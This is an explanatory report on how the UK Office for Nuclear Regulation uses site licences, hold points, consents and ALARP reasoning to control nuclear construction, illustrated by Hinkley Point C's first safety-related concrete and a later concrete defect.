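# Hold points and regulator consents in UK nuclear construction and commissioning, and what equivalents for AI would look like

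## Nuclear site licences and the idea of a hold point

Hinkley Point C is a two-reactor nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, south-west England. In November 2012 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's independent nuclear regulator, granted the site licence to NNB Generation Company (NNB GenCo), a subsidiary of the French utility EDF. The company could not pour the first safety-related concrete until ONR consented in March 2017.

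A hold point is a stage in a project that the licensee may not go past without permission. The licensee is the company that holds the site licence and is legally responsible for safety on the site. To clear a hold point, the licensee normally gives ONR a safety case, a set of documents arguing, with evidence, that the next piece of work is safe. ONR then decides whether the argument is good enough, based on the legal standard that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

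None of this surprised NNB GenCo. The licence was the first for a new UK nuclear power station in 25 years, and ONR had spent more than three years on it. On the day it was granted, the chief inspector, Mike Weightman, said it was not permission to start building safety-related plant, Modern Power Systems reported. ONR had decided that the company was fit to hold a licence but had not yet given it permission to build that plant, which most people would assume the licence did.

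### Where the licence came from

Britain's worst nuclear accident happened before the country had nuclear licensing. On 10 October 1957 a fire broke out in one of the two reactors that the government had built at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make material for atomic bombs. On 10 February 1958 the government announced that it would legislate for the licensing and inspection of reactors on land. Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, brought the Bill to the House of Lords that November.

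Mills said the Bill was needed because the electricity boards had several nuclear power stations under construction, a private firm had just started a research reactor, and the owners' obligations had to be defined without delay (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1958). Although the timing fits a response to the fire, Mills mentioned Windscale only when discussing insurance. Claims from the accident had come to less than £100,000, so a £5 million limit on an owner's liability looked ample.

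The Bill would not have covered Windscale in any case, because it exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran the site. Mills argued that licensing the Authority would require inspectors as expert in advanced research as its own scientists, which the government thought unnecessary and perhaps impracticable. Reginald Maudling, who took the Bill through the Commons in February 1959, made the same case, saying that the Authority's people knew most about the subject, so there seemed little point in having anyone license them (Hansard, 1959). This argument was weak, since one of the Authority's own reactors had caught fire only sixteen months earlier. Mills also made a better argument, that the Authority already had an absolute legal duty to prevent injury from its installations and was reorganising its safety work on the advice of a committee set up after the fire.

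The opposition had different doubts. Lord Wilmot asked why the government was legislating so early, when so little was known about the risks and almost all the likely applicants were public bodies. In the Commons, Sir Frank Soskice asked what was wrong with the licensing power ministers already had under a 1946 Act. Maudling answered that it could not give regular and definite assurance about how owners built and ran their reactors. Soskice also wondered whether anyone yet knew enough to foresee all the dangers, but he did not think this was a reason to put off starting.

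The Bill received royal assent on 9 July 1959, according to Hansard's index, and became the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act. Parliament consolidated the law in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which is still in force, though much amended. Section 1 forbids anyone to use a site for installing or operating a reactor without a licence. Hold points developed from Section 4, which covers the conditions attached to a licence.

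The Minister's power to attach safety conditions soon became a duty. Under the Bill as it stood in December 1958, reproduced in Hansard, the Minister "may" attach such safety conditions as he thinks fit. Under the 1965 Act as first passed, the Minister "shall" attach the conditions that appear necessary or desirable in the interests of safety, and may change them at any time. They can deal with design, siting, construction, installation, operation, modification and maintenance, so the power has covered building work as well as the running of the finished reactor from the start. Breaking a condition is a crime, both for the licensee and for anyone with duties on the site who broke it. In England and Wales the maximum penalty today is two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both.

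Maudling had expected the conditions to vary from case to case, but the regulator settled on a standard set, which now has 36 conditions. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021), the regulator had used nearly the same set at every site for about thirty years, which dates the change to around 1990. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, points out that ONR has discretion over what counts as "necessary or desirable", so the choice of conditions is still the regulator's.

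The powers have also moved from a minister to a regulator. When ONR licensed Hinkley Point C, it was still an agency of the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator. The Energy Act 2013 made ONR a corporation in its own right, and from 1 April 2014 the rewritten sections of the 1965 Act gave it the licensing power directly. Its staff are not civil servants. The government still has some influence, because the Secretary of State appoints most of ONR's non-executive board members and approves its strategy. Section 1 of the 1965 Act no longer exempts the Atomic Energy Authority.

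### Goals instead of rules

Most of the 36 conditions require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some subject, such as training, construction or commissioning (the stage at which the licensee makes the built plant work and tests it). None of them specifies how thick a reactor building's walls must be. The licensee has to work out what is adequate for its particular plant and then justify it. This is usually called goal-setting regulation.

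It changes the regulator's job. An ONR inspector has to judge whether the licensee understands the hazards of its plant and has shown that it can control them, rather than just check measurements against a rulebook. ONR publishes safety assessment principles, supported by more detailed technical guides, to keep those judgements reasonably consistent. It also examines some matters more closely than others. The current edition of its guide, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), describes ONR's assessment of a licence application as targeted according to risk.

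ALARP is the goal behind most of the others. It derives from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The licensee usually follows established good practice rather than doing a calculation, and ONR often accepts that as sufficient. Where good practice is unclear or does not fit, the licensee must keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble needed for the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it removes.

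The word "grossly" makes the test stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Suppose an extra backup pump would cost slightly more than the harm it is likely to prevent. An ordinary calculation would leave the pump out, but under ALARP the licensee has to fit it, and may refuse only when the cost far outweighs the benefit. ONR's definition gives no figure for "grossly", so there is room for argument, but the licensee has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

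The safety case is where the licensee makes that argument. Licence condition 14 defines it as "documentation to justify safety" through every phase from design to decommissioning, which makes it sound like a single document. For a new power station it is really a series of reports, each written for the work that comes next:

- a site justification report, to show that the geology, the surrounding population and hazards such as flooding are compatible with a nuclear plant;
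- a pre-construction safety report, to support the start of safety-related building;
- a pre-commissioning safety report, to support testing;
- a pre-operational safety report, to support the move towards running the reactor.

### Why a licence needs stops inside it

Of those four reports, ONR needs only the site justification report before it grants a licence, and the pre-construction report can come later. Its other requirements at that point are mostly organisational, such as enough competent people, control of the land, and working arrangements for the licence conditions that matter early on. A licence has no expiry date and can last from the first foundations to the final clean-up, which may take most of a century.

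So the regulator licenses a company before much of the safety case for the plant exists. This would matter less under a rulebook, because the company could build to rules that already existed when it was licensed. Under goal-setting, the closest thing to a rule for the foundations is the licensee's own safety case for them. If ONR had only the licence and its powers of inspection and prosecution, it might not discover a flaw in that case until the concrete had set. Prosecution would not repair the foundations, and by then everyone involved would have a strong motive to judge the mistake tolerable.

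ONR similarly explains that it sets hold points at key stages because safe operation depends on sound construction, and bad construction could have serious consequences for nuclear safety. These stages typically include pouring the first structural concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, commissioning steps such as the arrival of nuclear fuel on the site, and first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Significant changes to the plant later may also need permission. ONR chooses the stages to suit each installation, so they vary between projects.

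Each of those moments comes just before something that is expensive or dangerous to undo. Much other work has no hold point. A developer can clear the ground and put up non-nuclear buildings before it has a licence, with the Health and Safety Executive overseeing worker safety. Some work falls in between. ONR expects the developer to contact it before digging the foundations and laying the blinding, a thin bed of concrete beneath them, because errors at that depth may mean re-engineering later.

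### Licence, design, planning and permission

A nuclear project receives several approvals that are easily confused. When the Secretary of State for Energy and Climate Change gave Hinkley Point C planning consent in March 2013, ONR's *Planning consent decision for Hinkley Point C* (2013) listed the site licence and the acceptance of the reactor design as separate steps that ONR had already taken. None of these three approvals allowed NNB GenCo to pour the safety-related concrete.

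| Decision | Who makes it | What it settles | Hinkley Point C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site licence | ONR | Whether this company is fit to install and operate a reactor on this site | November 2012 |
| Generic design assessment | ONR and the environmental regulators | Whether a reactor design could meet British standards, wherever it goes | End of 2012 |
| Planning consent | The Secretary of State, for large stations in England | Whether the development may go ahead in that place | March 2013 |
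| Permission for a stage | ONR | Whether the safety case supports starting the next piece of work | March 2017, for the first safety-related concrete |

The approvals are only loosely connected. NNB GenCo got its licence while the regulators were still assessing its reactor design, as World Nuclear News' *First site licence for UK new build* noted at the time. The company also still needed environmental permits. Before granting the licence, ONR had separately examined the company's arrangements for complying with licence conditions 1 to 36, the subject of ONR's *Licence Condition Arrangements* (2012).

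Generic design assessment is the youngest of the four. The regulators developed it in response to the government's Energy Review of 2006, so that a reactor vendor could find out early whether its design had a serious problem. It is voluntary. The full version has three steps, each more detailed than the last, and ends with a design acceptance confirmation that is generally valid for ten years. The assessment assumes a generic site with a stated range of conditions, and does not consider who will run the plant. A shorter two-step version leaves the detailed examination until later, but it must still be done before ONR allows safety-related construction. Even a full acceptance guarantees neither a licence nor a later permission. It does reduce the risk of unexpected problems later, and ONR ranks the routes into licensing by that risk, from "lowest risk" for a completed three-step assessment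 to an application with no design review, which it will not accept. In May 2026 the regulators revised the process, with a target of two years and a policy of using overseas regulators' assessments, according to *ONR, EA and NRW streamline new reactor approvals* (LNB News, 2026).

Planning consent covers the use of land, and ONR does not decide it. A company can get planning consent and a nuclear site licence in either order, so it can hold a licence for land on which it has no right to build a power station. If planners refuse consent, the company can apply again, ask ONR to remove the licence, or let another company take over the site. That company would need its own licence, because a licence belongs to one named corporate body and cannot be transferred.

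Sizewell C, a planned sister station on the Suffolk coast, showed how much of a licensing decision concerns the company. ONR held back the licence in 2022 over the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land. Both affected whether the licensee would control its own site, though neither concerned reactor engineering. ONR (2024) granted the licence once the company had resolved both issues, but said that nuclear-related construction still could not start. Licensing early benefits ONR because the company then has to carry out the rest of its design and safety work under the licence conditions.

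## The legal powers that stop and release a project

ONR's main power over the construction of a new plant is in paragraph 4 of licence condition 19 (LC 19(4)). ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), written for its inspectors, contains the text of all 36 conditions and marks each regulatory power in colour. The handbook is still current, and ONR cited it in its April 2026 licensing guidance, along with the 2023 edition of its guide to permissioning. Permissioning is ONR's term for controlling an activity by requiring ONR's permission first.

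LC 19 covers any new plant "which may affect safety", and the licence defines safety as the safety of people on or off the site. LC 19 requires the licensee to have procedures, called "arrangements", for controlling construction. Under LC 19(4), these arrangements must "where appropriate" divide the construction into stages. So the licensee decides where each stage ends, and ONR can require consent only at those boundaries.

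ONR can check the influence this gives a company over its own regulation. Under LC 19(2), ONR can require the licensee to submit any part of the arrangements for approval, and under LC 19(3) the licensee cannot then alter that part unless ONR approves the change. For example, the licensee would need ONR's approval to merge two approved stages and so avoid a stop. ONR also expects the arrangements to define hold points, where appropriate, and to recognise ONR's power to require consent.

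Under LC 19(4), "where ONR so specifies", the licensee may not start the construction, or move from one stage to the next, without ONR's consent. Until ONR issues a specification (the document that names a stage as needing permission), the licensee can go ahead under its own procedures. Once ONR has issued one, the licensee has to wait for ONR's answer, and LC 19(4) sets no deadline for it.

LC 19(4) also contains no test for granting consent. In practice, ONR looks for an adequate safety case and adequate procedures for managing safety.

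Under the rest of LC 19(4), the arrangements must require "adequate documentation to justify the safety" of the proposed construction and, where appropriate, provide for the licensee to send it to ONR. This duty does not depend on a specification, so a licensee has to make a safety argument even for stages that ONR never intends to examine.

### The same wording in other conditions

ONR groups LC 19 with four other conditions that control changes to plant. These cover design changes during construction (LC 20), commissioning (LC 21), modifications and experiments on existing plant (LC 22) and decommissioning (LC 35). All five use almost the same wording: the licensee divides the work into stages, ONR may specify that a stage needs consent, and the licensee must document why the work is safe. LC 36, which covers changes to the licensee's organisation, has some of the same features.

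| Condition | Work covered | Must the licensee classify the work by safety significance? | Can ONR require consent for a stage? | Can ONR order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC 19 | Building or installing new plant | No | Yes, 19(4) | Yes, 19(5) |
| LC 20 | Changing the design of plant under construction | Yes | Yes, 20(4) | No |
| LC 21 | Commissioning | No | Yes, 21(4) | No |
| LC 22 | Modifying existing plant or experimenting on it | Yes | Yes, 22(4) | Yes, 22(5) |
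| LC 35 | Decommissioning | No | Yes, 35(5) | Yes, 35(7) |
| LC 36 | Changing the organisation or its resources | Yes | No | Yes, 36(6) |

LC 1 defines a modification as any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. A licensee that changes its argument for why a pump is safe has therefore made a modification, even if it leaves the pump alone. ONR could not sensibly examine every modification, so the conditions on modifications require the licensee to classify each one, which helps ONR find the few that matter.

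The two gaps in the last column are less serious than they look. ONR could respond to a worrying design change during construction by halting the construction itself under LC 19(5). It could stop a commissioning test under LC 31, its general power to shut down operations.

### Halting work and withdrawing permission

A specification only works for problems that ONR anticipates. If ONR discovers a problem later, LC 19(5) lets it direct the licensee to halt construction, even partway through a stage. LC 22(5) gives ONR the same power over modifications, and LC 35(7) over decommissioning. LC 35(6) is a rare power to make a licensee start work, which ONR can use to require decommissioning to begin when that appears to be in the interests of safety.

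LC 31 is the broadest stopping power. It lets ONR direct the licensee to shut down "any plant, operation or process on the site" within whatever period ONR chooses. ONR would do this for a matter of major or immediate safety importance, and it lists such shutdowns among the uncommon uses of its powers.

Under all of these powers, the licensee needs ONR's consent to restart work that ONR has halted. A halt therefore creates a new hold point that the licensee did not choose. The licensee has to persuade ONR that it can safely resume, and ONR can keep the work stopped without proving that the problem persists.

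LC 1(3) also allows ONR to modify, revise or withdraw, in whole or in part, an approval, direction or consent it has already given. The condition mentions only those three, but ONR has taken legal advice that the right extends to all the formal powers in the licence, according to its guide for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023). ONR processes a withdrawal much as it would a new permission. Withdrawing a consent presumably matters most before the licensee has used it. Once the concrete is in place, a direction to halt the next piece of work would be more useful.

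### The six primary powers

Specification, consent and direction are three of six "primary powers". They are primary because they appear in the licence conditions, so a licensee that disobeys one commits an offence. ONR uses each by issuing a licence instrument, a formal numbered document. LC 1 requires every such communication to be in writing.

| Power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
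| Specification | Names something that the licensee must submit, do or get permission for | Naming a construction stage that needs consent, LC 19(4) |
| Consent | Allows the licensee to carry out an activity | Allowing that stage to start, LC 19(4) |
| Approval | Accepts a document or procedure and freezes it | The terms of reference of the licensee's nuclear safety committee, LC 13(2) |
| Direction | Orders the licensee to act | Shutting down a plant, LC 31(1) |
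| Agreement | Accepts a course of action that the licence would not otherwise allow | Suspending an approved operating rule for a time, LC 23(6) |
| Notification | Tells the licensee of a requirement or a judgement | Telling the licensee that someone is unfit to supervise operations, LC 12(5) |

ONR gives consent for an activity and approval for a document or a set of arrangements. Even if ONR has fully approved a licensee's construction arrangements, the licensee could still need consent before it builds anything under them.

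Most consents are required only if ONR has issued a specification, but a few are always required. Under LC 3(5), for example, the licensee always needs ONR's consent to transfer the freehold of its site. Specifications create hold points for the first arrival of nuclear material at a new installation, under LC 4(5), and for restarting a reactor after planned maintenance, under LC 30(3). ONR can also create a hold point by direction, as when it halts construction, or by notification, which LC 21(8) provides for just before operation begins. Only a consent can release a hold point based on a primary power, however ONR created it.

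### From specification to consent

Suppose a licensee wants to pour the foundations of a reactor building. Long before the work is due, it draws up a schedule of the points at which it thinks ONR may want to stop the project, which ONR calls "candidate" hold points. It reviews the schedule with ONR at regular meetings so that they can agree which hold points ONR will use, what evidence each will need, and when inspectors must be available. ONR issues a specification that names the foundations as a stage needing its consent.

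While the licensee is still preparing its safety case, ONR's lead inspector meets the licensee's staff to find out what they plan to build, what the main hazards are and how they will show that the risks are ALARP. ONR calls this early engagement. The meetings let inspectors object to a poor idea while it is still easy to drop, but ONR is wary of them. If its staff attend too often or in large numbers, they can distract the licensee and weaken ONR's independence. The licensee may also assume that ONR has accepted a draft because nobody objected to it.

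The licensee then has to finish its own checks. LC 13 requires a nuclear safety committee with at least seven members, and a meeting counts only if at least five attend, including one who is independent of the licensee's operation. The licensee must send ONR a full record within 14 days of each meeting. It can reject the committee's advice, but it must tell ONR that it intends to and explain why.

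ONR expects the licensee to submit the safety case only after the licensee's final internal committee has cleared it. If time is short, ONR may accept a late-stage draft so that its specialists can start reading. But it tells them to give no formal feedback until the final version arrives, because otherwise they would be helping to write the argument they later have to judge.

Once it has the request, ONR goes through six steps, which it describes in ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023):

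1. The lead inspector confirms that the licensee needs a decision from ONR before it can go ahead.
2. ONR works out how much examination the request deserves.
3. Specialist inspectors assess a sample of the evidence, chosen according to risk, and may inspect the site.
4. ONR reaches a proposed decision, taking into account the advice of the licensee's safety committee and the views of other regulators.
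5. Colleagues challenge the proposal, more or less thoroughly depending on how significant it is.
6. ONR tells the licensee the result.

Inspectors check only a sample of the safety case, so a consent does not certify that every calculation in it is right, and an error outside the sample can pass through a hold point. For the foundations, a civil engineer at ONR might check the analysis of how the base would behave in an earthquake and leave most of the drawings to the licensee's own checkers.

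The lead inspector sets out the evidence in a project assessment report, ONR's written justification for granting or refusing a permission. An independent inspector checks the draft instrument, including the licence number, the wording of the condition and the references to the licensee's documents. These details matter because the instrument has legal force, and a consent that cited the wrong version of a safety case could leave doubt about what ONR had allowed. ONR then issues the consent, generally with a covering letter, and the licensee may pour the foundations.

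ONR typically advises licensees to plan on three months for a permission. This is not a legal limit, and the time depends on the scope of the request, when it arrives and whether the submission is good enough. ONR wants licensees to submit early enough, as far as they reasonably can, that its decision does not delay the project. A licensee that submits its safety case only a week before a concrete pour is responsible for most of the resulting delay.

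### Who may sign

ONR lets less senior staff impose a hold point than release one. Under ONR's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025), a superintending inspector can issue specifications, agreements and notifications within his or her area of competence. Only the Senior Director of Regulation can issue, modify or withdraw consents, approvals and directions, though he or she can delegate this authority to other directors of regulation. The chief nuclear inspector grants licences, but can delegate a particular case to a director.

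A superintending inspector can name the foundations as a stage that needs consent, but a director has to let the work begin. This seems safer, because a mistaken stop wastes time and money while a mistaken release may be impossible to reverse. It is less convenient for a licensee that thinks a stop is unnecessary. The arrangement also makes halting work slower, since a direction normally needs a director too. ONR makes an exception for a nuclear emergency, when a superintending inspector can issue directions and consents.

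The Energy Act 2013 gives regulatory decisions to the chief nuclear inspector, who answers to ONR's board for how well ONR regulates but decides individual cases independently. The board's chair and non-executive members take no part in these decisions.

### Derived powers

ONR often prefers not to use its primary powers. It tells its inspectors that these powers are inflexible because of their legal status, and "often unnecessary for controlling activities". The alternative is a derived power, which comes from the licensee's own procedures and has no statutory force.

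Under the same duty to "make and implement adequate arrangements", a licensee can choose to write into its arrangements that certain work will not begin until ONR has agreed to it. ONR can then use the procedure as though it were its own power. Licensees do this mainly in their arrangements for licence conditions 19 to 22, 35 and 36. NNB GenCo, for example, had a procedure called "Define, Manage and Release Key Hold Points", which ONR examined before granting the Hinkley Point C licence.

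A company that voluntarily gives ONR a veto knows that ONR could specify the same hold point under a primary power, so it gives up less than it appears to. In return, it can adapt the system to its own plant and, after consulting ONR, update it as circumstances change. ONR argues that derived powers also encourage licensees to regulate themselves well. But the powers differ from site to site, so an inspector has to learn each licensee's procedures before using the powers.

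Licence instruments under derived powers come in four forms:

- An agreement allows the licensee to start an activity after ONR has assessed its safety justification. ONR uses this form far more than the others.
- An acknowledgement confirms that ONR has received a proposal, and by implication lets the licensee proceed.
- A specification calls in a proposal that would not normally need ONR's permission, because ONR thinks the licensee's classification understates its importance to safety.
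- A notification tells the licensee either that ONR plans no formal action, so the work may go ahead, or that ONR intends to assess the proposal, in which case the work should wait.

Three of these names are also used for primary powers, which causes some confusion. For example, an agreement to start a construction stage usually uses a derived power, but an agreement to suspend an operating rule under LC 23(6) uses a primary one. The reader has to check whether an instrument cites a licence condition or the licensee's arrangements to know which kind of power it uses.

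ONR can release some hold points without a licence instrument. It formally calls this "enhanced implementation management and control". This is also the narrower sense of "flexible permissioning", a term ONR uses more broadly to include instruments under derived powers. ONR can give the release in an ordinary letter or e-mail, in the minutes of a properly constituted meeting with the licensee, or in an entry in an ONR report. The licensee's arrangements must specify which of these count. ONR still records its reasons, but in a shorter document called a permissioning decision record.

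ONR mostly uses the lighter method for work of lower safety significance, but it can also use the method alongside a licence instrument. For instance, after formally agreeing to a complicated modification, an inspector might set several smaller hold points to check that the licensee is carrying it out as promised.

ONR's lightest option is to receive a safety submission "for information only". The inspector tells the licensee, normally by e-mail, that ONR will take no formal action, and the licensee proceeds under its own arrangements. This is barely a hold point, but ONR learns about the work and gets a chance to object.

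### What happens if a licensee ignores a hold point

If a licensee starts a specified stage without consent, ONR can prosecute it for breaking a licence condition. Going ahead without consent is itself the breach, so ONR does not have to show that the work was dangerous.

A licensee that ignores a hold point set under a derived power does not commit an offence by that act alone, because derived powers are "working level administrative arrangements" with no statutory basis. ONR would then consider using a primary power to take control of the work, such as a direction to halt construction under LC 19(5). Its earlier use of a derived power does not limit its right to do this. It would also consider other enforcement action in proportion to the safety significance of what happened.

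The licensee might still have broken the law. LC 19 requires it to implement its arrangements as well as write them, and a company that ignores a hold point in its own procedures has arguably failed to implement them. The breach would be of LC 19(1), not of ONR's agreement. It would be harder to prosecute than a missing consent, because the case would depend on what the licensee's procedures required and how far it departed from them.

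ONR's inspectors also have enforcement powers that do not depend on the licence. According to ONR, the Energy Act 2013 lets them serve an improvement notice on a company that is breaking certain legal requirements, or a prohibition notice where an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. A prohibition notice would suit an unsafe crane, but it is poorly suited to a flaw in a foundation that might hurt someone only after the reactor has started, perhaps ten years later. The powers in LC 19 deal with such problems much more directly.

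A derived power is legally weaker, but ONR can back it with its primary powers. A licensee that ignored an agreement would probably delay the project, and ONR would be unlikely to rely on its procedures next time. The practical weakness is that ONR might find out only after the licensee had poured the concrete. A direction to halt would then come too late for that stage, as would a prosecution for ignoring a consent.

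### How inspectors choose

The type of permission should match the hazard. In its latest licensing guidance, ONR expects to use a combination of primary and derived powers on a new installation. For each proposal, ONR tells its lead inspectors to consider:

- the risk and the potential hazard;
- how complex the work is;
- how novel it is;
- the margins of safety;
- what the equipment is capable of;
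- the effect on the plant's most important structures and systems;
- how much the safety case relies on people responding correctly;
- the licensee's regulatory history.

ONR does not weight or score these factors, so two inspectors could reach different answers. Because the factors cover the people running the plant as well as the plant itself, a routine modification by a licensee with a poor record may deserve a formal hold point when the same work by a licensee with a better record would not. Novelty matters partly because a new kind of design has less established good practice to support its ALARP argument.

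Inspectors also choose how to gather evidence. They usually assess the safety case on paper, sometimes with a readiness inspection of the licensee's people and procedures. For lighter hold points, an inspection alone may be enough. ONR suggests this for work that mostly follows existing procedures or contains nothing novel or highly hazardous, and for decommissioning tasks whose safety depends more on operators' actions than on engineered equipment. It can also suit work that ONR itself judges to be urgent, and the latest in a series of similar permissions, where the inspector needs to examine only what has changed.

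The licensee assigns each proposal a safety category. ONR generally targets proposals in the highest category and lets those in the lowest go ahead without its intervention. This gives the licensee an incentive to classify work too low, so ONR wants arrangements that also let it call in minor proposals, in case they have been misclassified. It also watches for large projects split into many small proposals, each minor enough to escape attention, although together they would rank much higher. For big projects, it recommends occasionally sampling the low-category work to check whether the classification is honest.

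### Decisions likely to cause a dispute

ONR has an "enhanced decision-making process" for exceptional circumstances, when a permission is too difficult for one senior inspector to decide alone. A decision may qualify if it would temporarily raise the risk in order to reduce it in the long run. Moving decaying waste out of an old store might do this, since the waste is more exposed during the move than before or after it. A decision may also qualify if it relies heavily on the strategic factors in ONR's enforcement model, or is likely to attract outside scrutiny or a serious challenge from the licensee.

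Either the decision maker or the division's director can start the process any time before ONR formally accepts the project assessment report. The normal assessment continues unchanged. When ready to sign the report, the decision maker first sends it unsigned to the consultees, who typically include another superintending inspector and an independent inspector. The covering email explains why the decision needs extra care and asks for a written answer, normally within five working days.

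Each consultee must say unambiguously whether they support the decision. To avoid "group-think", consultees may not discuss the matter or share their answers until all of them have replied to the decision maker.

The decision goes through only if every consultee supports it. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, the director may call a review panel, where the specialists who did the work can explain it in person. The decision maker then either signs the report or rejects it and asks ONR's staff or the licensee to do more work.

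The consultees answer separately, but they all read the same report, and their job is to judge the decision rather than repeat the assessment. If the specialists missed a problem, two colleagues with five working days are unlikely to find it. They are better placed to notice that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence, or that the team has grown too used to a weak argument.

### Why ONR stops work that is not yet radioactive

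Most construction hold points come years before nuclear fuel arrives on site. Pouring concrete poses no radiological hazard, and neither does "inactive" commissioning, when the licensee tests equipment without radioactive material. A licensee could reasonably ask why ONR does not wait and judge the finished plant before fuel arrives.

ONR says its main reason is to prevent "the foreclosure of options". An early choice can rule out a safer one later, even if it poses no danger at the time. ONR wants to judge, when the licensee makes that choice, whether the risks will be ALARP once the hazard appears. It also wants to guard against what it calls "negative" or "reverse" risk arguments, in which the licensee cites the cost of changing what it has already built as a reason not to change it.

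Because the ALARP test weighs cost against safety benefit, the law may no longer require a safety improvement once construction has made it expensive. Suppose a design puts two sets of safety cables in one corridor, where a single fire could destroy both, and separating them would bring a safety benefit worth £5 million. Moving one set on the drawings costs £1 million, so the licensee plainly has to do it. Once the building is finished, the same change means cutting through thick concrete walls and costs £200 million. The licensee can then argue that the cost, at 40 times the benefit, is grossly disproportionate, even though the danger from fire is the same.

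Strictly speaking, money that the licensee has already spent should not count, because ALARP compares the benefit of a further measure with its cost from now on. But the earlier spending paid for the walls that now make the measure more expensive to install. A licensee that builds first can therefore benefit even if it carries out its ALARP analysis honestly afterwards.

Almost every engineering decision closes off some alternative, so the foreclosure argument could justify stopping work too often. If ONR stopped work each time, it would end up approving the whole design piece by piece, and the licensee would pay for the delays. This is one reason why the choice of permission has to depend on the hazard. The foreclosure argument also explains why ONR names early enabling works as a case where it may intervene despite a low safety category. A trench that fixes the route of a cooling pipe,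 for example, may carry almost no risk itself but still prevent the licensee from reducing a larger risk later.

A hold point just before the concrete is poured can also come too late. By then the licensee may have finished the detailed design, ordered the equipment that has to fit inside the building and hired the builders, so changing the layout is already expensive. ONR therefore tells inspectors to raise the problem during early engagement if they know or suspect that a licensee intends to rule out a safer option. At that stage inspectors can only advise, but the licensee knows it will need ONR's permission later.

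## Hinkley Point C from licence to plant installation, 2012 to 2021

More than four years passed between the Hinkley Point C licence and the first consent. ONR had expected to go at least three years without reporting formally on NNB GenCo, so the two agreed to hold a practice assessment, according to ONR's (2017) project assessment report for the first concrete. Inspectors assessed the company during 2014 much as they would for a hold point, although no work depended on the result. They concluded that its organisation was approaching the standard they would want for a first consent, but that some areas needed more attention and staff. They planned to keep monitoring its safety culture, quality assurance, and the staffing and testing of its supply-chain processes.

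### Choosing the stops

NNB GenCo drew up the list of hold points, placing them where badly planned or executed work would sharply increase the risk to nuclear safety. ONR chose to control two under its primary powers and issued both specifications in October 2016, the month after the government gave the station final approval. One covered the first safety-related concrete on the site, and the other the base of the first reactor, unit 1. In December ONR added a hold point for the unit 1 pumping station under a derived power, because it expected a long gap between the other two. ONR had already said in March, in its *Hinkley Point C* (2016), that it could specify a hold point at any other stage of construction or commissioning.

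For each release ONR grouped its assessment under the same five themes, which it calls cornerstones:

- the design and safety case;
- organisational capability, which includes safety culture and the supply chain;
- compliance with the licence conditions;
- conventional health and safety, and fire safety;
- nuclear security and safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons).

Specialist inspectors reported under each theme, and ONR's project inspector weighed their recommendations in the project assessment report.

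### First nuclear safety concrete, March 2017

The first hold point, numbered 1.2.1, covered the "technical galleries". These are mostly underground concrete tunnels that carry cooling water, gases and electricity to the two reactors and other buildings. ONR considered them relatively straightforward to build. It was more interested in how their position constrains where other buildings can go and how their size limits what the company can later run through them.

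ONR therefore checked whether the cooling-water pipes had enough spare capacity for a later increase in flow, and whether the tunnels had room for the pipes, cables and maintenance workers. It also examined a redesign of the ventilation in the safeguard buildings, which house reactor safety equipment. A larger ventilation system might have needed larger buildings and so a different site layout, although the galleries did not depend on the ventilation itself.

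NNB GenCo wanted to start building the galleries before it had finished its main safety case, a new pre-construction safety report due in July 2017. It relied instead on the 2012 version of the report and a separate justification for the galleries. ONR had warned when it assessed the 2012 version that it would not be enough for a decision on the nuclear island, the group of buildings around the reactor. But ONR was willing to accept that version together with the separate justification for the galleries.

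Inspectors for civil engineering, external hazards (such as floods and earthquakes), and radioactive waste and decommissioning each concluded that the first version of the justification did not support consent. They raised several "level 3" regulatory issues, on a scale where level 1 is the most serious. An inspector can close a level 4 issue alone, but closing a level 3 issue needs the agreement of an internal ONR board. NNB GenCo supplied more evidence, and ONR closed the issues before it granted consent.

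The generic design assessment had also left 716 findings for a future licensee to resolve. ONR wanted 42 of them dealt with before the first concrete was poured, and NNB GenCo chose to work on another 82. For some of these, ONR accepted evidence of adequate progress instead of a complete answer.

ONR examined the company at least as broadly as the design. Inspectors covered 17 organisational subjects in seven reports and were satisfied with almost all of what they found for that stage of the project. The main exception was the supply chain. Audits had found weak nuclear safety culture among suppliers, and ONR had a "regulatory concern" about how NNB GenCo managed AREVA, the French company making major reactor components. ONR went ahead because the galleries did not depend on AREVA's work.

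Some of the checks concerned funding and land rather than mainly engineering. The Energy Act 2008 requires an approved plan to fund decommissioning before a licensee uses its site. Without one, ONR would have hesitated to grant consent because it might have been permitting an unlawful act. ONR also confirmed that NNB GenCo had signed a long lease on the land.

The company asked for consent on 16 December 2016 and confirmed in February 2017 that it had finished the last actions required by its own release procedure. ONR issued licence instrument 509 with a letter dated 7 March. Nuclear Engineering International dated the consent 28 March and noted that it covered only the galleries, not the construction of the whole station.

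### Faulty concrete and an amber rating

According to Construction Enquirer's *Concrete problems hit Hinkley Point tunnels*, about 150 of the first 60,000 cubic metres of concrete were faulty, in a short stretch of the galleries, and the company decided to replace them. The contractors had built nothing on top of the faulty section, and it was not part of the reactor's foundations.

The physical damage was small, but ONR took the causes seriously. It investigated deficiencies in the "substitution concrete" (concrete that replaces unsuitable ground beneath a structure) where the first safety-related building work was under way, almost certainly the same concrete. NNB GenCo carried out its own investigation. ONR then raised three level 3 issues:

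- under LC 17, which covers management systems, weaknesses in leadership, quality management and the reporting of problems to more senior staff;
- under LC 19, failures by NNB GenCo and its main contractors to carry out their duties under the construction procedures;
- under LC 20, weaknesses in controlling design changes made on the site.

Only months earlier, ONR had judged the company's arrangements under all three conditions good enough for the first concrete. That judgement may have been reasonable at the time. Work on the site had mostly been moving earth, laying temporary roads and putting up offices and concrete plants, so inspectors could read the procedures for safety-related construction but had seen few people use them.

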